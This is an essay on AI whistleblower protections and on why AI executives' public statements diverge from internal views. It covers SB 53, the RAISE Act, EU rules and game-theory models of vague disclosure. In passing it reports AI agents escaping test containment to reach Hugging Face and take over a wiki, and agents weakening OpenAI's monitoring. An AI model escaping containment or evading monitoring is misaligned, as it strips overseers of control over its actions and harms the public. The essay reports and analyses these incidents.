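In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Dataconomy (2024), 11 of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, endorsed the letter.

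The signatories wrote that AI companies had themselves acknowledged risks as grave as extinction. They complained that the companies held a great deal of private information about what their models could do, while broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from sharing their concerns. An executive can therefore talk about extinction in general terms while contracts prevent his staff from describing a problem with a specific model.

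Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, and in a letter of 1 July 2024 they asked it to enforce its rules swiftly (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower rewards, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A month later, Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned about the agreements. OpenAI says it has since corrected them.

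The complaint had a firmer legal basis than the June letter, because an SEC rule already forbids such agreements. Imposing one breaks the rule, even if the company never enforces it. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

Anthropic had used a milder kind of agreement. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that some past severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. Severance is extra money offered to people who leave, so refusing it costs them less than losing pay they have already earned. McCandlish said Anthropic was removing such terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Outsiders know little about what Google DeepMind asks departing staff to sign. The two signatories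 who had worked there objected to confidentiality agreements in general, but the letter doesn't quote any company's contract.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

The law usually protects the job of an accountant who reports that her employer is faking invoices, but not that of a researcher who warns that next month's training run may produce an uncontrollable model, because no law forbids the training run. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies a section of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier labs, and that section covers only reports that somebody has broken a law or regulation. A federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government.

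Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its tests and reach Hugging Face. If she had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

### California's SB 53

California narrowed this gap with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue is above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.

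A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" may report it without showing that anyone has broken the law. But the law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would a huge cyberattack that a person had directed.

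The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside safety group. Under California's older law, any employee, whether or not SB 53 covers them, can report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors, whom labs often hire to test their models, from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these late changes. The title is too harsh, since covered employees gained a right they had lacked, but the fine for retaliating against one of them is only $10,000.

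SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The largest developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million.

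This ban doesn't cover most of the public statements that critics say AI companies got wrong, because jobs, mental health, child safety and water are not catastrophic risks as the law defines them. OpenAI could also keep quiet about the German wiki without breaking the ban, because silence is not a false statement. Its July 2026 statement that its tests ran "in a highly isolated environment" is a more plausible violation, although OpenAI could reply that the people who wrote it did not know about the earlier escape.

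That defence became a little weaker in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, executives replied that the tests had to move fast, and OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered the lawmakers' earlier questions in August. The warnings should have made executives slower to vouch for the tests, even if they do not show that executives knew an agent had escaped.

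SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The Medicare breach probably doesn't count, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October come closer, since the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the model materially increased catastrophic risk. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the public will get only an anonymised annual summary.

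California has started to take action against OpenAI. In September 2026, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported a complaint by the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. The state was already investigating the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 15 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also alleges that the company is a public nuisance, a much older legal charge (Scripps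 News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that by November the state was proposing independent monitors inside the labs.

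### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that Fisher Phillips says watered it down, and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Reed Smith says large developers will then have 90 days to tell employees about their rights under it. According to AI Law Wiki, the act includes protections for employees who report safety concerns. New York needed these protections less than California did, because its general labour law already protects workers, including contractors, who report a serious danger to public health or safety.

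The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and, in some circumstances, a whistleblower's relatives. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have ignored a report or the danger is imminent. But like California's older rules, it has the weakness of covering only breaches of the law, in this case EU law. The EU's AI Act reduces that weakness by creating more duties that a company can breach. The Act's whistleblower clause was due to apply from August 2026.

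In May 2025, the Republican US senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

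| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety staff; any employee for violations | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Employees of large developers | Safety concerns | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, some relatives | Breaches of EU law | Directive in force; AI Act clause due August 2026 |
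| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers; violations | Proposed; in committee as of June 2026 |

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried to add nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, to the annual defence bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Three newer bills would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws.

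### What still deters people from speaking

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood and METR were the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

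OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right. Disappearing messages could be a sign of leaking or just a common privacy setting. A company also has good reasons to keep details of unreleased models confidential. But Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days before the firings, OpenAI had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Employees who saw a colleague lose his job over his contacts with an evaluator might reasonably decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. SB 53 would not help them much, since METR is not among the recipients it lists.

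Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes retaliation easier for covered employees to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must provide "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway.

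Money can keep people quiet even without a threat in their contracts. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, and anyone who stays at a lab to collect such shares has a reason not to annoy its managers. Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, because employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic's employees will depend less on such sales now that the company is listed, but they may worry that public criticism would lower the value of their shares.

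Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. A March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage people from speaking because they don't know the agreements are unenforceable (cited by Sayidali and colleagues). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are promising many subpoenas. Some employees may find it easier to answer a subpoena than to volunteer what they know.

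A researcher known for criticising one frontier AI company may also worry that the others won't hire her, since there are only a few. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both partners in a couple often work in AI, and SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family. Tom Cunningham, who criticised OpenAI in his farewell message, found a job at the non-profit METR, but non-profits can seldom match frontier labs' pay.

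## Why public statements and internal views diverge

Some former OpenAI employees kept quiet because they feared losing their shares. Executives have other reasons to say less, or sometimes more, than they believe. The table compares one public claim from each of nine disputes with the private evidence. "Strength" means how well that evidence shows what the speaker or the company's staff believed or had been told at the time.

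| Subject | Public claim | Internal evidence | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Altman, 2024: people are already good at working with things smarter than themselves | Secondhand accounts of chief executives' private fears | Weak | Unclear |
| Jobs | Amodei, June 2026: "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss | Anthropic's economists had seen no significant effect so far | Moderate | Possible overstatement |
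| Mental distress | Altman, October 2025: OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems | "Code Orange" message about losing users; OpenAI's own tests | Moderate | Unclear |
| Child safety | Meta, August 2025: examples of romantic chats with children were an error | The rules containing them, which three departments had approved | Strong | Understatement |
| Water | Amazon: it will return more water than it uses by 2030 | Leaked plan advising against publishing how much it used | Strong | Understatement |
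| Military use | Altman, February 2026: OpenAI's principles are in its Pentagon contract | Altman telling staff they have no say over operations | Moderate | Mild understatement |
| Safety record | OpenAI, July 2026: tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" | One team had seen an agent reach the internet in May | Strong | Understatement, perhaps unknowing |
| Risk reports | Anthropic, August 2026: research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Private version: plausibly above 2 | Strong | Mild understatement |
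| Exit agreements | Altman, May 2024: he did not know about the threat to vested shares | His signature on documents containing it | Moderate | Unclear |

Five rows show understatement, and only the one on jobs leans towards overstatement. These rows are poor evidence of how often leaders understate risks, because journalists have little reason to report an internal memo that matches the press release. Some private remarks did match public ones. For example, Altman told both the public and his staff that he had rushed the Pentagon deal.

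### AI in general and a company's own products

AI leaders talk more freely about distant dangers than about harm that somebody could sue them for today. Amodei has given odds on a civilisation-scale catastrophe, whereas OpenAI has never named the leaders who decided against calling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. But there are exceptions. Two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were in distress, and Anthropic's prospectus was vaguer about extinction than about what its models had already done.

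The cases fit somewhat better with the idea that leaders speak more openly about AI in general than about their own companies' products and decisions. A warning about the whole technology doesn't commit the speaker to recalling or fixing anything. Altman will say that AI could escape human control, but OpenAI kept quiet for weeks after learning that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Amodei likewise shared his doubts about technical safeguards in military work, which applied to Claude too, only with his staff.

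AI leaders' candor about extinction risk is also largely untested. Nobody has leaked a frontier lab's internal estimates of that risk, so there is little to compare their public statements with.

### Lawsuits and investors

Fear of lawsuits probably affects how AI companies word their public statements, as in "concerns have been raised," more than whether they speak at all. If it were the main cause of the gap between their public statements and internal views, companies would be most guarded where victims can sue and most forthcoming where the law punishes omissions. Some of the record fits this pattern. OpenAI went to court to avoid giving British Columbia's privacy commissioner information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and Anthropic told investors that litigants might use its warnings against it. But Amazon's planners worried about headlines and regulators, not plaintiffs, and OpenAI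 published its most damaging report on the Hugging Face breach in the same week that it received a subpoena about the incident.

The need to attract investors is a popular explanation, but it is hard to test. The Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as a chance to look like cautious market leaders just when they needed to raise money by selling shares. Other commentators thought the same share sales had made Altman sound calmer about jobs. Perhaps both are right, but we can't learn much about either alarm or reassurance from an explanation that fits both equally well. Showing that a share sale shaped a particular statement would take a document like Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message, which showed that OpenAI wanted a friendlier ChatGPT to win back users. No such document about a share sale is public.

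### Competition and politics

Competition best explains why leaders warn about a race and keep running in it. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry acting together. Such a proposal can be sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 20% if every lab races, 19% if only hers slows down and 5% if they all do. She would have good reason to call for a general slowdown and little reason to begin one alone. Her warning would match her private view even though her conduct conflicts with it.

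Competition can also lead companies to understate risks. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered warnings about monitoring by citing the need for speed. A company in a hurry has less time to look for problems and more to lose by disclosing them. But rivalry sometimes leads companies to disclose more. OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract, and then tightened their terms, in a week when Anthropic's refusal had led many people to ask what the contract allowed.

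The effect of political pressure is clearest in Amodei's case. He described the quarrel with the Pentagon much more mildly in public than to his staff, and the government, which could cut off his company's customers, was listening to his public statements. That pressure doesn't explain why Altman and Amodei kept calling for regulation in September 2026, after Trump had called the danger a hoax. They may have feared voters or a future Congress more than the president, or they may have believed what they were saying.

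### Different audiences and divided companies

Leaders sometimes say different things to different audiences without changing their beliefs. Amodei spoke cheerfully to bankers about jobs and published a grave essay a month later. He may have held the same view both times and told each audience the part that suited the occasion.

One rough test of candor is whether the speaker would mind each audience seeing what the other was told. Altman probably wouldn't have minded much if the public had heard him tell staff that the military makes operational decisions, since Amodei had already said so publicly. Anthropic's two versions of its August report do worse on this test, because the franker wording revealed no trade secrets that the public version had left out.

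Other gaps come from honest disagreement. Peter McCrory and Amodei disagree about the prospects for jobs, and OpenAI's staff disagreed over Van Rootselaar's account. People can disagree like this without hiding anything, but a company is not being candid if it then presents itself as unanimous.

Bad news can also fail to reach senior leaders, as may have happened before OpenAI's July statement about isolated tests. Comparing public statements with "what the company knew" makes this look like deceit, because a company's knowledge is scattered among thousands of employees and their emails.

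Umoh borrows a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people who think an institution is going wrong can leave ("exit") or stay and argue ("voice"). Those who leave can talk more freely but lose their access, so the public hears most from people whose inside knowledge is going out of date. Umoh adds that the longer someone has worked on a technology they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are dissenting on principle or seeking absolution.

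### Leaders who persuade themselves

An executive who has to defend a product every day may come to believe the defence. This is hard to study in ordinary life, because people usually argue for things they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by running experiments at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 motions, such as whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement.

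Debaters learned which side they would argue, prepared for 15 minutes, and filled in a survey just before speaking. They rated how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side. They also estimated how likely teams arguing their side in other rooms were to win, which did not depend on their own skill.

The researchers paid debaters for accuracy in a way that rewarded honesty. A debater who gave a statement a probability of 70% had a 91% chance of winning the prize money if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Someone who privately thought the odds were even but reported 70% to favor their own side would therefore have a 71% chance of winning, compared with 75% if they reported 50%.

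Debaters assigned to opposite sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. Fifteen minutes after they learned their side, their factual beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points and their confidence in the two positions by about 6. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed to 5 points, but the gap in confidence had widened to 8. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Among more experienced debaters, the effect on factual beliefs was about half as large, but the effect on confidence was just as large. However, when the researchers asked debaters before the debate to divide money between charities, they found little sign that the assigned side affected the choices.

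These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and students given fifteen minutes are in a very different position from chief executives with fortunes at stake. Years of advocacy could produce a much larger shift, or practice could protect against it. Schwardmann and colleagues do cite a study in which managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

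Self-persuasion may also benefit the person doing it. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their own test results when they learned they could earn money by convincing others, and greater confidence made them more convincing. At the debates, where speakers were assigned a side, those whose beliefs happened to match it scored higher.

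This cause differs from the others because the leader believes what he says. If Altman had talked himself into believing that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health problems, his private messages would match his post on X, and both could be wrong. The disagreement would then be between him and his staff. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described roughly this when they told the journalist Mills that executives had lost touch with the risks. The same cause can affect people who sound the alarm. Someone who has warned about extinction for ten years may have become surer of it than the evidence warrants.

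### Why interested speakers stay vague

An executive who knows exactly how large a risk is may still be unable to convey it, even to listeners who want to believe her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why with a simple model.

A simple model treats the risk as a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely as far as listeners know. Listeners want to estimate the risk correctly, while the executive wants their estimate to be too low by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the listeners' estimate and the estimate that side wants. Nobody checks the executive's statements or punishes her for them.

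Suppose an AI leader wants listeners to believe a figure 0.1 below the true one. If they believed whatever figure she gave, she would subtract 0.1 from the truth. They would expect that and add it back, so she would subtract 0.2, and so on until they could learn nothing from the exact figures she gave.

Two vague words can survive. Suppose she says "low" for any risk below a cut, c, and "high" for any risk above it. Listeners who hear "low" settle on the middle of that range, c/2, and those who hear "high" settle on (1 + c)/2. For the arrangement to hold, she must be equally happy with either word when the risk is exactly c. She would like listeners to think c − b, so that value has to lie halfway between the two judgements:

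c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b

Suppose a leader wants listeners to think the risk is 0.1 lower than it is (b = 0.1). She then says "low" for any risk from 0 to 0.7 and "high" for anything above that. Listeners therefore estimate the risk at 0.35 when they hear "low" and 0.85 when they hear "high". If the true risk is 0.65, she wants them to think it is 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so she says "low".

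Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a general rule for a speaker who wants listeners' judgement to be lower than the truth. She can convey N messages only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is her bias. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, 0.05 allows three, and 0.1 allows only "low" and "high". From 0.25 upwards, the cutoff between "low" and "high" reaches the top of the scale, so she would never say "high" and listeners learn nothing from her. "We take safety very seriously" is about as uninformative, because every company would say it whatever the risk.

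Vagueness hurts the executive too. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives her average loss as the listeners' average squared error plus b². With two words her loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if everyone learned the truth. Listeners allow for her bias, so on average she gains nothing from it, and their confusion adds to her loss. She would be better off if she could commit in advance to full disclosure, for example by giving an independent auditor the right to publish.

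The model is also a reason to give admissions more weight than reassurances. A statement that the risk is "high" places it in the top 30% of the scale, while "low" places it only somewhere in the other 70%.

The model is simpler than real disputes about AI. It assumes that the speaker knows the risk, but nobody knows the risk of extinction. It assumes that listeners know which way the speaker is biased, but David Sacks thinks AI leaders want the danger to look larger, while Coxon thinks they want it to look smaller. It also assumes that listeners are never fooled on average, which probably overestimates the public.

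### Statements that are costly or easy to check

The result changes if the speaker can prove claims. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) shows that the full truth can then come out through a process called unravelling. Among companies with data centres, the one that uses the least water would publish proof of it. Listeners would then assume that the silent companies were worse than average, so the next best would have a reason to publish too, and eventually only the worst would have nothing to gain. Amazon published its total in 2026, when it could report using about a tenth as much water per unit of electricity as Google. But unravelling requires an audience that notices silence, and in 2022 Amazon's staff did not expect their audience to notice silence about power-station water.

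Penalties for false statements also help keep speakers honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, is about speakers who face such penalties. Perjury law and securities law both impose them.

Conduct that could lose a company money is more convincing still. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms knowing that Hegseth might blacklist it. The judges who declined to suspend the blacklisting in the spring accepted that the company could lose money, according to IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. A company that only pretended to care about surveillance would probably have signed. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic was right about the danger, and it won the company some admirers, but talk alone would have put much less money at risk.

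Rival speakers can sometimes keep each other honest. Wolitzky describes cases in which a listener learns the whole truth from two biased advisers because a lie by one would contradict the other. This works only if the advisers speak independently.

### When silence is justified

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

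The case for keeping the methods secret is strong. Banks and hospitals need months or years to replace their encryption, while criminals would have access to a published attack the same day. Those at risk can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. The companies told them to move to newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies also said openly that they were withholding something, which Amazon never did about its water. They informed the authorities who could act, though outsiders have only the companies' word that they did so "promptly".

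Anthropic had published other findings on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the attack they described would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. Anthropic published research that was harmless for the time being and withheld research that might not be, as a company acting in good faith would.

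Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. The joint statement cites this second view with approval but does not mention that the government had asked the labs to pause, so readers got one side of an argument without learning that there was another. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the request followed months of private talks with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. Admitting to the request would probably not have helped an attacker.

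The companies also described the danger mildly, saying the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". According to VandeHei, they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. These statements can all be true, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them in two years. But the joint statement was more reassuring than the NSA's notice.

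Secrecy can do harm even when it is justified. The companies neither named nor ruled out the kind of mathematics that Bitcoin relies on, so its owners had to guess whether it was affected. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose briefly from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then fell back. Voters also can't judge a safety regime they haven't heard of. VandeHei says that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

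The reason for silence should also weaken with time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, so the methods may have to stay secret for some time after that. But the dates of discovery could be published much sooner, which would let outsiders check whether "promptly" was accurate.

### A change of mind or a change of message

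One way to judge a leader's change of position is to ask what he could have learned in the meantime. New information more plausibly explains Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down than Altman's retreat on jobs, for which Altman cited no figures.

People who have changed their minds usually tell everyone, including those who won't like it, and act differently afterward. A new forecast with a number and a date is also a good sign that the change is real, because the speaker could be proved wrong again. Altman gave neither a number nor a date when he backed away from his earlier position on jobs.

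Private records from before and after the change would be the best evidence. They could show whether the leader had private doubts first and then changed his public statements to match, or changed only the message while his private view stayed the same. The experiments on debaters suggest a third possibility, in which he changes the message for tactical reasons and comes to believe it some months later, by which time he would pass any test of sincerity.

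Altman's own messages from the spring of 2026 would help show whether he believed what he told Matt Comyn about jobs on 26 May. If he was still telling colleagues in April to expect heavy losses of entry-level work, and no new data reached him before he spoke to Comyn, he was probably reassuring people. If he was already telling colleagues that he had been too pessimistic, he meant what he said.
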